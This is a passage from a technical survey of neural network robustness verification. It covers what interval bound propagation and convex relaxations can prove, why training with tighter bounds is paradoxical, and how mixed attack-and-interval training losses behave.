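For each new case, a logic solver compares the fixed modes with these records and can either reject the case immediately or work out the modes of further ReLUs. Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou and tested it on finding robustness limits, splitting the input set, and finding small sets of input features that are enough to determine a prediction. Reusing the records made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

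## 2019 to 2026: the same function can be easy or hard to certify

Two networks can give the same output for every input in a box and still get different answers from a verifier. In the small example, IBP answers "unknown" because its lower bound on the margin is −1.5. Adding one ReLU changes this. Instead of 2.5 − h1 − h2, let the network compute

margin = 0.5 + ReLU(2 − h1 − h2).

On the square, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so the new ReLU always passes its input on and the margin is the same as before. But IBP now bounds 2 − h1 − h2 between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output between 0 and 2, and the margin between 0.5 and 2.5. That is the margin's true range, so IBP proves the property.

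The extra ReLU cuts off values that the intervals allow but no input produces. Whoever adds it must already know that the maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, which the verifier was supposed to establish. It also doesn't help on every box. For ε = 0.5, the true minimum margin is 1.5, and IBP gives a bound of 0.5 with or without the extra ReLU.

### A nearly exact network for every continuous function

The proof of a general theorem relies mainly on clips like this one. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a ReLU network such that IBP gives nearly exact bounds on every box in the set. If f ranges from l to u on a box, the interval IBP computes for the network lies inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ].

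A box can be a single point, so the network's outputs are also within δ of f. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the network.

The proof builds the network in three steps.

1. **Slice the function.** Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Adding up the part of f in each slice gives back f.
2. **Build each slice from bumps.** Lay a fine grid over the inputs. A bump is a small network that outputs 1 on a rectangle of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points. For each slice, add up bumps that cover the places where f is clearly above the slice, then clip the sum at 1.
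3. **Add the slices.** Multiply each slice's output by δ/2 and add the results to the minimum of f.

Clipping limits the error that intervals introduce, because no slice can contribute an error larger than its own height. For a given box, the slices well below the minimum of f give exactly 1, and those well above its maximum give exactly 0. The slices in the middle do range from 0 to 1, so their intervals are exact. Only two slices near each end of f's range can be wrong, so each end of the final interval is off by at most δ.

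Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = −x³ + 3x and five slices, so δ is 1.6. On the box from −1 to 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, and IBP on the network gives −2 to 1.2. The upper bound is below the true maximum of f because IBP soundly bounds the network, which only approximates f.

A trained network computes a continuous function, so the theorem applies to it. A second network with nearly the same outputs must exist, on which IBP can prove nearly everything that a complete verifier could prove about the first. Baader and colleagues conclude that if certified training does not find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

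The error δ can be made small enough not to affect classification. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier that is robust on a set of images and whose output never touches the decision threshold anywhere in their boxes. If δ is smaller than the minimum distance between the output and the threshold in those boxes, the new network gives every image the same label as the original classifier, and IBP proves all of them robust. The paper also extends the theorem beyond ReLUs to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. The activation function only has to allow the construction of a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number makes it close to a step, and the bumps can be built from steps.

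### Building that network is hard

The construction is far too large to use. For images with m pixels, Wang and colleagues' version uses 4m + 2 ReLUs per bump, compared with 10m − 3 in the original proof. For MNIST, that is 3,138 ReLUs per bump instead of 7,837. The number of bumps can still grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

A cleverer construction can't avoid the difficulty in general. Wang and colleagues study the simpler task of estimating, to within δ, the lowest and highest output of a given network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. This is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2. For larger δ, or δ equal to 1/2, it is trivial, because answering 1/2 for both is always close enough.

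The proof again encodes a 3-SAT problem as a network. The network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the formula has a solution and at most 1/2 − δ if it has none, so even a rough estimate of the maximum solves the 3-SAT problem. Suppose a fast method could convert any network into an equivalent one that suits intervals and is small enough to run. Running IBP once on the result would give this estimate, so the method would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

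The clip in the small example required knowing the answer in advance, and this theorem shows that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. However, the theorem is about converting arbitrary networks. Certified training is easier because it only has to find some network that fits the training data and on which the bound works well.

### Intervals can come close but not all the way

The approximation theorem always leaves an error of δ, and for some tasks no network can eliminate it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, use a one-dimensional dataset of three points, with 0 labeled positive and −2 and 2 labeled negative. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so boxes of any radius below 1 around them don't overlap, and a perfect classifier would be robust at every such radius.

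The following network is a perfect classifier in this sense for any K of at least 1:

f(x) = 1 − K·ReLU(x − c) − K·ReLU(−x − c), where c = 1 − 1/K.

The function is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. For K = 1 it is 1 − |x|. On a box of radius r around 0, at most one of the two ReLUs can be active at a time, but IBP's bound allows both to reach their maximum together. IBP therefore proves the network robust at x = 0 only for r below 1 − 1/(2K). This limit is 0.5 for K = 1, 0.95 for K = 10 and 0.995 for K = 100. All these networks are robust at the same radii, but the ones with larger weights are easier for IBP to certify.

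No value of K brings the limit to 1, and Mirman and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network does either. A network that is right at every radius below 1 must be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it outputs 0 at both points. They also prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, there is a box strictly between those inputs for which IBP's interval includes that output. So IBP's interval includes 0 for some box strictly between −1 and 1, and IBP can't prove that the output stays positive there.

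The two theorems are compatible because the approximation theorem lets us choose a radius first, such as 0.995, and then build a network for it, while the impossibility theorem rules out a single network that works at every radius below 1. The correct output approaches 0 near −1 and 1, so an error of any fixed size eventually makes the proof fail as the radius gets closer to 1.

Mirman and colleagues present their impossibility theorem as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy, then about 60%, and ordinary accuracy, above 95%. I doubt that explanation, partly because of the approximation theorem. It shows that if the boxes around differently labelled images stay a fixed distance apart, there is a network that IBP can certify on all of them. The impossibility theorem applies only when the boxes are allowed to grow until they touch.

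The limits are tighter for networks with a single hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart with alternating labels and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each. They prove that if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, IBP cannot certify all of them at radius α for any network with one hidden layer. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are too many. If no interval proof is required, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points.

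### Exact bounds from tighter relaxations

Tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions have at least one ReLU network for which the relaxation computes the exact output range on every input box. It covers only continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, because ReLU networks can't compute any others. The answers for functions of one input are as follows, where a convex function is one whose graph bends only upwards.

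| Relaxation | Never-decreasing or never-increasing functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | open |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open |
| All ReLUs in a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ on the function |x|. When |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on the box from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 2. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum.

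A tighter relaxation also gives exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. A convex function with k bends can be written with one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2^k resulting networks. If the relaxation's lower line is always zero, only one network of a similar form gives exact bounds. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore have more good solutions available, if researchers can solve the optimisation problems that such training causes.

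With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, the larger of x and y. One network for it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. The whole expression is then at most (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. This failure is surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range.

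Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions, so some point on the line x = y has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its mode or switches exactly on that line. They show that a network with a single ReLU can replace the original in this neighbourhood without loosening the triangle bounds. This smaller network has to compute the expression above, whose bound is too high.

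It matters that the bound must be exact on every box. On the unit square alone, clipping at 1 corrects the bound. But on a square of side s along the line x = y, the unclipped bound is too high by s/2, and clipping at 1 doesn't help on a small square near the origin. Each box needs its own correction, and a finite network can contain only finitely many. If an error of δ is acceptable, squares with sides up to 2δ need no correction, so the approximation theorem can still hold.

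### Relaxing whole layers together

Relaxing ReLUs jointly avoids this particular failure. Since x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y on the unit square, and adding y gives an upper bound of exactly 1. The bound on ReLU(x − y) depends on y as well as on x − y. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses such bounds to find the exact range of the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, relaxing just one ReLU per layer in this way.

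They also prove that no relaxation of this kind is exact for every network, even if it treats each layer as a whole and does so perfectly. Their example starts with two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

Later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the output is therefore 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. Constraints from later layers can't remove this point from the relaxation, so the lower bound is 0.

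Mao and colleagues prove that for any input polytope and any size of error, there is a ReLU network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is off by at least that much. Scaling up the network's output weights makes the error as large as desired.

A relaxation that covered all the layers of the example at once would be exact. If it can cover only a fixed fraction of a network's layers at a time, such as 90%, Mao and colleagues make it inexact by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. Each of these layers applies an extra ReLU to u1 and u2, which doesn't change the function because u1 and u2 are never negative. With enough such layers between the inputs and the final output, the relaxation can no longer connect the two directly, and it again allows the false point (1, 1).

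Mao and colleagues prove that, for any single input polytope, any network can be rewritten as an equivalent one that has exact bounds under the best layer-by-layer relaxation. The rewrite adds a clip at the network's true minimum and maximum, which must already be known, so the method isn't a practical algorithm. They contrast this with the failure of triangle relaxations on max(x, y), but the comparison is uneven because their theorem fixes one input set, while the earlier result requires exactness on every box. For one fixed set, a clip at the true limits makes even interval bounds exact, as it did in the small example. The result for the maximum is better evidence that joint relaxations can do more, because with two inputs the same network has exact bounds on every box.

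For a complete verifier, the difference is in the number of cases it must check. Mao and colleagues compare searches that must find the exact range of the output. With single-ReLU relaxations, the search finishes a case only when every ReLU in it is stable. With the best layer-by-layer relaxation, it can finish some cases earlier, so it never needs more of them in the worst case and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The comparison does not account for the time each case takes.

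### Making a network harder to verify

Rewriting a network as an equivalent one can also make an easy verification problem hard. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen do this deliberately with ReluSplitter, which takes a network and a property and produces a network that computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose a value a inside a network lies between 1 and 3, so that a ReLU applied to it is stable. Let t = a − 2, which lies between −1 and 1. Then

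a = 2 + ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t),

because one of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other supplies the size of t. The function is unchanged, but the stable ReLU has given way to two unstable ones.

Interval bounds lose no precision here, because each new ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the result still lies between 1 and 3. Linear bounds do become less precise. When a = 2, t is 0, and the upper line for ReLU(t) allows 0.5 while ReLU(−t) may be 0. The relaxation therefore allows a value of 2.5 where the network always produces 2. The overall range is still correct, but the relaxation loses the exact relation between this value and the rest of the network, and linear bounds depend on such relations.

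In the small example, both hidden units are stable on the smaller rectangle, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, and linear bounds give the exact minimum margin of 0.5. Each hidden unit's value a lies between 0 and 1.5, so it can be replaced with 1 + ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(1 − a) without changing the function. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, but the relaxation of the rewritten network allows each to be 4/3. The lower bound on the margin falls to 2.5 − 8/3, or about −0.17, and the verifier returns "unknown". IBP gives −0.5 before and after the change.

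A complete verifier can recover the proof by splitting on whether the first hidden unit's value is above or below 1. The verifier can then represent that unit exactly again, and the lower bound rises to about 0.17 in both cases. One split takes little computation, but a large network can contain many such pairs. A verifier that detected the pattern could avoid the splitting by adding the equation ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t to its constraints.

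Li and Nguyen developed the tool because many existing test problems had become too easy for modern verifiers, while others remained too hard to distinguish between verifiers. They also proposed a benchmark for the yearly competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the benchmark starts with problems from earlier years, including ACAS Xu and networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It includes the original problems and rewritten versions, which keep the same property but get three times the time limit. The networks include fully connected and convolutional ones.

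The benchmark returned in 2026. Ladner and colleagues note that the organisers generally don't know the correct answer to a competition problem in advance. Pairs of equivalent networks provide a partial check, because the property must hold for both or for neither. If a verifier reports a proof for one and a violation for the other, it has made a mistake, unless rounding explains the difference.

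## 2021 to 2026: what training on intervals does to the weights

Networks that suit intervals exist for every continuous function, but certified training has to find one by gradient descent. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods are based on interval bound propagation (IBP).

In theory, a tighter bound should do at least as well as a looser one, and Jovanović and colleagues give a short proof. If CertA is a tighter bound than CertB on every network, then on the weights where CertB certifies the most images, CertA certifies all of those images too, so the best weights for CertA certify at least as many. They assume that training finds the best weights.

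In practice, training with a tighter bound often doesn't lead to higher certified accuracy. The hBox bound tracks linear relations exactly through affine layers and stable ReLUs, uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs, and is provably tighter than IBP. Yet "On the Paradox of Certified Training" reports that when the same convolutional network was trained on MNIST at ε = 0.3, hBox certified 83.7% of the test images and IBP certified 86.8%.

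### Losses that jump

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to how the training loss changes with the weights. A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so it can't be used to predict a sudden jump a short distance away.

CROWN's lower bound can jump when a network parameter changes slightly. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable parameter w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP gives exactly 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, depending on which end of the ReLU's input range is further from zero. When w is slightly negative, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1, but when w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to about 0 as w rises past zero, although the true minimum stays at 1.

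The jumps in hBox occur where a ReLU becomes stable. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) always outputs 0. While w is below 1, both ReLUs are unstable and hBox treats their outputs as independent, so its lower bound is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, the two terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

IBP and DeepZ have no jumps, but DeepZ has what the paper calls high sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the team shifts the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and writes each bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach, which is 1 for IBP and hBox. For DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) of each unstable ReLU also depends on δ, so the degree can multiply from layer to layer. With four ReLU layers of 400 units, the team's formula allows a worst-case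 degree of more than a trillion. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The table shows results for networks trained and certified with the same bound, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The area score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for an ordinary MNIST network, so a higher score means a tighter bound. CROWN-IBP here means training on that bound throughout, without switching to intervals at the end.

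| Bound | Area score | Free of jumps | Low sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 74.0% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 57.0% | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 70.5% | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 64.2% | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 57.3% | 70.2% | out of memory |

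Every bound except IBP has at least one of the two faults. The results fit the explanation, but they don't show how much harm each fault does. The paradox also depends on the setting. At ε = 0.1, training the fully connected MNIST network with DeepZ certified 92.5% of the images, compared with 89.5% for IBP. At ε = 0.3, doubling the learning rate put CROWN-IBP nine points ahead of IBP on that network.

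A more controlled experiment deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. One version widened every range by a fixed amount before each ReLU. Another widened it by an amount that varied in a sawtooth pattern and never exceeded the fixed amount, which made the bound tighter but added jumps. With the fixed amount set to 2, the fixed version certified 73.4% of MNIST images on average. A sawtooth version with widely spaced teeth certified 78.3%, and one with teeth 300 times as close together certified 24.9%. Extra tightness therefore helped only when there were few jumps. But closer teeth also have steeper sides, which may have caused some of the harm.

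The team also tried to repair the existing bounds. Removing one fault often introduced another or loosened the bound, and none of the repaired versions outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sensitivity in the loss are the problem, smoothing it should make tighter bounds more useful. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. For the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, averaging turns the sudden drop at w = 0 into a slope, but too much averaging flattens the loss or moves its minimum.

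Their faster method averages the gradients of two randomly altered copies of the network, which only doubles the cost of training. They tried it on a small convolutional network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and certified every result with the complete verifier MN-BaB:

| Training bound | Ordinary gradients | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.88% |

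IBP ranked first when training used ordinary gradients and last when it used averaged ones. Zhang and colleagues had conjectured that linear bounds restrict the weights too much. These results suggest that the restriction is not the only problem, because the same linear bounds produced a better network once the loss was smoother.

Smoothing can't explain every difference, though. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, training with IBP gave 45.36% certified accuracy, while training with DeepPoly gave 53.16% without averaged gradients and 54.91% with them, so DeepPoly had most of its advantage without smoothing.

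At larger ε, Balauca and colleagues tried a slower, gradient-free method that compares the loss of many randomly altered copies of the network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it raised DeepPoly's result from 66.69% to 74.28%, still below the 77.23% that IBP reached with ordinary gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowered DeepPoly's result slightly, from 22.97% to 22.19%. They say it is unknown whether the faults they addressed explain the whole paradox.

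### When intervals are exact

A smooth loss makes IBP easier to train with, but it doesn't explain how such a loose bound can certify so much. The weights must also change to suit interval bounds, which doesn't happen when networks are trained with DeepZ, CROWN or CROWN-IBP. On the convolutional MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with DeepZ, DeepZ certified 69.8% of the images at ε = 0.3 and IBP only 0.4%.

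Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out what has to change. They began with linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. A two-layer linear network computes W2W1x. Suppose the input box has radius ε in every coordinate. IBP multiplies the radii by |W|, the weight matrix without its minus signs, at each layer:

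after the first layer: |W1|ε
after the second layer: |W2||W1|ε

But the two layers together are equivalent to one layer with the matrix W2W1, and IBP is exact for a single affine layer. The true radius is therefore

|W2W1|ε.

This calculation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation.

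If we remove the ReLUs from the small example and set the output to h1 + h2, then W2 = [1, 1] and W1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

W2W1 = [2, 0], so the true radius is 2ε
|W2||W1| = [2, 2], so IBP's radius is 4ε

Propagation tightness is the true width divided by IBP's width, and in this example it is 0.5. If both rows of W1 are (1, 1), both calculations give [2, 2] and a radius of 4ε, so the tightness is 1.

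The second network has exact intervals, but its true output range is twice as wide as the first network's. High tightness means that IBP measures a network's range accurately, not that the range is narrow or the network is robust.

The two radii agree under a simple condition on signs. The effect of input j on output i is a sum over the hidden units k:

(W2W1)ij = sum over k of (W2)ik · (W1)kj

Each term is the effect along one path from the input through a hidden unit to the output. Adding the absolute values of the terms gives the same result as taking the absolute value of their sum only if no two terms have opposite signs. IBP is therefore exact on every input box if and only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have effects of opposite sign. The example breaks this condition because x2 affects the output by +1 through h1 and by −1 through h2.

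This condition restricts what the network can compute. If none of the weights is zero, the signs of any three entries in a two-by-two block of W2W1 determine the sign of the fourth. If W2W1 is a 10-by-10 matrix, only 19 of its 100 signs can be chosen freely. No such network can output both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 while keeping its intervals exact. A network with some zero weights can do so by using a separate hidden unit for each output, but this requires more width.

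The error from ignoring cancellation can also build up over time in a network that feeds its state back into itself. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with a two-number state. At each step, the network multiplies the state by 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), then adds an input of size at most ε. The multiplication rotates the state and shrinks it by about 15%, so the state's length never exceeds 4.7ε. IBP ignores the minus sign, so its box grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step and has a radius of more than 22,000ε after 50 steps.

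Mamba, an architecture used for language models, avoids this loss because it multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1. Since no factor is negative, nothing can cancel from one step to the next. The ranges IBP computes for each step's factors and inputs can still be loose, but the repeated updates add no further looseness.

### Random weights are far from exact

In a network with random weights, paths through different hidden units are as likely to oppose each other as to agree. If there are d hidden units, a sum of d terms with random signs typically grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. Mao and colleagues calculate that a two-layer linear network with normally distributed weights has an average true radius divided by average IBP radius of

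√π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)), or about √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. For 500 hidden units the result is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide.

The ratio gets much smaller with depth. With L layers, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, so a six-layer network with 500 units in each hidden layer has a ratio below 0.0002. This helps explain why Wong and Kolter found intervals hundreds of times too wide in a random network. Making all the weights smaller doesn't help, because it shrinks both radii by the same factor. ReLUs help slightly by switching off about half of the paths, which raises the two-layer value by a factor of about √2 in wide networks.

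### Measuring tightness in ReLU networks

The true output range of a large ReLU network is usually too hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness in an extremely small box around an input. As long as no ReLU's input is exactly zero, each ReLU either stays active or stays inactive throughout such a box. One can then drop the inactive units and apply the formulas for linear networks to the rest.

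The boxes used in robustness problems are larger, and some ReLUs change mode inside them. A comparison with exact ranges, computed by mixed-integer programming for a small convolutional network, shows how much this matters. On MNIST, the measure's average error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05, the radius used in training, and 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for a network trained on PGD attacks, while for an IBP-trained network the measure was consistently about 1.2% too high. These errors are much smaller than the differences between training methods, although the check covers only a small architecture.

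### Does IBP training make the intervals tighter?

The small example suggests that training with IBP should tighten its bounds. When x2 had an adjustable weight w, training on IBP's worst-case loss lowered w. Without the ReLUs, the true radius of that network stays at 2ε while IBP's is 2(1 + w)ε, so the tightness is 1/(1 + w), which rises from 0.5 to 1 as w falls from 1 to 0.

Mao and colleagues prove a more general result for linear networks. They split the training loss into the ordinary loss and the extra loss that IBP adds for the box. Under their assumptions, a very small gradient step that reduces the extra loss cannot reduce tightness, although a step that reduces the ordinary loss can.

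The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The loss is cross-entropy, and every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
- Tightness has the same value for every pair of input and output.
- Small changes to the weights affect the true radii proportionally much less than they affect IBP's radii. If the true output radius is at most 10 when ε = 1, a ratio of 1/41 between these effects is small enough.

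The last assumption is very restrictive and never holds for a two-layer linear network whose weights can all change independently. In such a network, changing a weight in one layer changes a path's effect at a rate equal to the matching weight in the other layer. Apart from the sign, this rate is the same for the true radius and IBP's radius. The true radius is never larger than IBP's, so its proportional change is never smaller. The team has formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, so the doubt is about how many networks the theorem covers.

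Experiments give better evidence that training raises tightness. They used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with values of ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP training, tightness rose with ε until it reached 0.98, while training on PGD attacks barely changed it. IBP training gave lower certified accuracy than the less restrictive methods for ε up to 0.005, but from 0.01 upwards the easier proofs outweighed the loss of ordinary accuracy.

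### Why width helps more than depth

A narrow layer can make intervals loose even after training. Suppose a linear network compresses an image with very many pixels into 100 numbers and then reconstructs it. If the images vary in only 100 directions, the reconstruction can be perfect. But Mao and colleagues show that if those directions are random, a box of radius ε around the image has an average true radius of about 8ε after reconstruction, while IBP gives about 64ε. A layer as wide as the image can copy every pixel and keep the box exact.

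Wider networks also did better in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, adding layers increased the share of training images that IBP could certify up to seven layers, and reduced it beyond that. Widening the standard seven-layer network to as much as 16 times its usual width kept increasing the share, though the gains shrank.

On an MNIST network with six fully connected hidden layers, increasing the width from 100 to 400 units per layer raised IBP-certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89%. Accuracy rose because the wider network was easier to fit to the task, even though its intervals were looser (tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803).

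### How much tightness a proof needs

A complete verifier does not need exact intervals, because it uses tighter bounds and can split the cases those bounds leave unresolved. Mao and colleagues compare training methods that depend on IBP to different degrees. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R trains mainly on attacks and adds a weak interval penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the full input box. The table covers CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, all with the same four-layer architecture.

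| Training | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

The networks differ in how their weights combine. Intervals are about 1,000 times too wide for the PGD-trained network, 30 times too wide for IBP-R and 1.25 times too wide for IBP. Ordinary accuracy falls as the intervals become tighter, from PGD to IBP-R to IBP. A complete verifier certifies about 11 percentage points more of the test images for IBP-R than for IBP, even though IBP-R has much looser intervals.

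The size of that gap is uncertain because the accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. Mao and colleagues also report results for a seven-layer network, with MN-BaB given 1,000 seconds per image. On that network, IBP-R certified 60.87% and IBP 55.85%, a lead of only five points.

Some adaptation seems necessary. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods after tuning them all more carefully. At ε = 2/255, attacks on the PGD-trained network failed for 72.41% of test images, which suggests that it was often robust. But MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. *CTBENCH* also found that certified networks have sparser activations (fewer active units). A sparser network has fewer paths that can cancel, but this doesn't prove that sparsity makes it easier to certify.

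SABR can vary the amount of adaptation within one method by changing the size of the box that training passes through IBP. With ε kept at 2/255, shrinking the box at first raised both ordinary and certified accuracy, although tightness fell sharply. Certified accuracy stopped improving when the box's radius was about 40% of ε and tightness fell below 0.5. In further experiments, tightness depended mainly on the size of the box and much less on ε.

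At ε = 8/255, stronger adaptation helped certification. On the four-layer architecture, IBP-R had a tightness of 0.124 and certified 27.9% of the images, while IBP had a tightness of 0.977 and certified 31.0%. SABR had a tightness of 0.950 and certified 31.2%, and its ordinary accuracy was six points higher than IBP's.

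## 2022 to 2026: better certified networks that are costly to verify

Since 2022, the leading certified training methods have used losses that combine an attack with an interval bound. The resulting networks are more accurate on unperturbed inputs than IBP-trained networks, but their interval bounds are looser, so certifying them often requires a complete verifier.

### Losses that mix attacks with intervals

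The true minimum margin over the input box lies between two numbers that training can compute quickly. The margin at an attacked input, m_adv, is never below the true minimum, and IBP's lower bound, m_IBP, is never above it. If L(m) is the training loss at margin m, three of the new losses are:

- **SABR:** L(m_small), where m_small is IBP's lower bound over a smaller box near the attacked input
- **CC-IBP:** L((1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP)
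- **MTL-IBP:** (1 − α)·L(m_adv) + α·L(m_IBP)

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, places a box of radius λε around the attacked input and moves it inwards if needed to keep it within the full box of radius ε. Setting λ = 0 gives training on attacks, and λ = 1 gives IBP training.

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced CC-IBP, which averages the margins, and MTL-IBP, which averages the losses. They call a family of losses expressive if raising one number from 0 to 1 continuously increases the loss from the attack loss to the IBP loss. SABR is expressive, with λ as that number, and so is Exp-IBP, which averages the logarithms of the two losses.

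CC-IBP's average is not always a valid lower bound, unlike CROWN-IBP's, because the attacked margin can be far above the true minimum if the attack fails.

In the small example, the true minimum margin on the full square is 0.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.47. With α and λ set to 0.1, the table compares an attack that reaches the minimum at (1, 0) with one that gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), where the gradient is zero.

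| Loss | Attack reaches (1, 0) | Attack stuck at (−0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| SABR | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| CC-IBP | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| IBP | 1.70 | 1.70 |

With the stuck attack, all three mixed losses fall below 0.47, so they are no longer upper bounds on the worst case.

TAPS, from 2023, splits the network into a first part h and a second part g, and uses IBP to compute a box B that contains everything h can output. It then uses an attack to search B for a point v at which g has a low margin, and trains on L(margin of g at v). IBP makes B too large, which raises the loss, and the attack may miss the worst point in B, which lowers it. A variant, STAPS, begins with SABR's small box. According to De Palma and colleagues, these methods improved on SABR's results but were more complicated and slower to train.

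De Palma and colleagues also found that, for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, a mixed loss does not necessarily work better when it is closer to the true worst-case loss. Carefully tuning any of their three new losses gave large improvements over earlier results on reduced-size versions of ImageNet, so the exact formula seems to matter less than being able to adjust how strongly training favours narrow intervals.

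The attack can be weak, and most of their experiments used a single gradient step from a random starting point. Training on single-step attacks alone is risky, because a network can stay robust to them while its robustness to PGD suddenly drops to almost nothing. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that Exp-IBP can prevent this drop when tuned to do so.

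### Why the certificate is still valid

Pure IBP training can prove robustness as it runs. With two classes, an IBP loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means the lower bound on the margin is positive. A mixed loss below 0.69 does not prove robustness. For example, if the small network's constant is 1.9 instead of 2.5, CC-IBP's loss with the stuck attack is only 0.20, but the network is not robust on the square.

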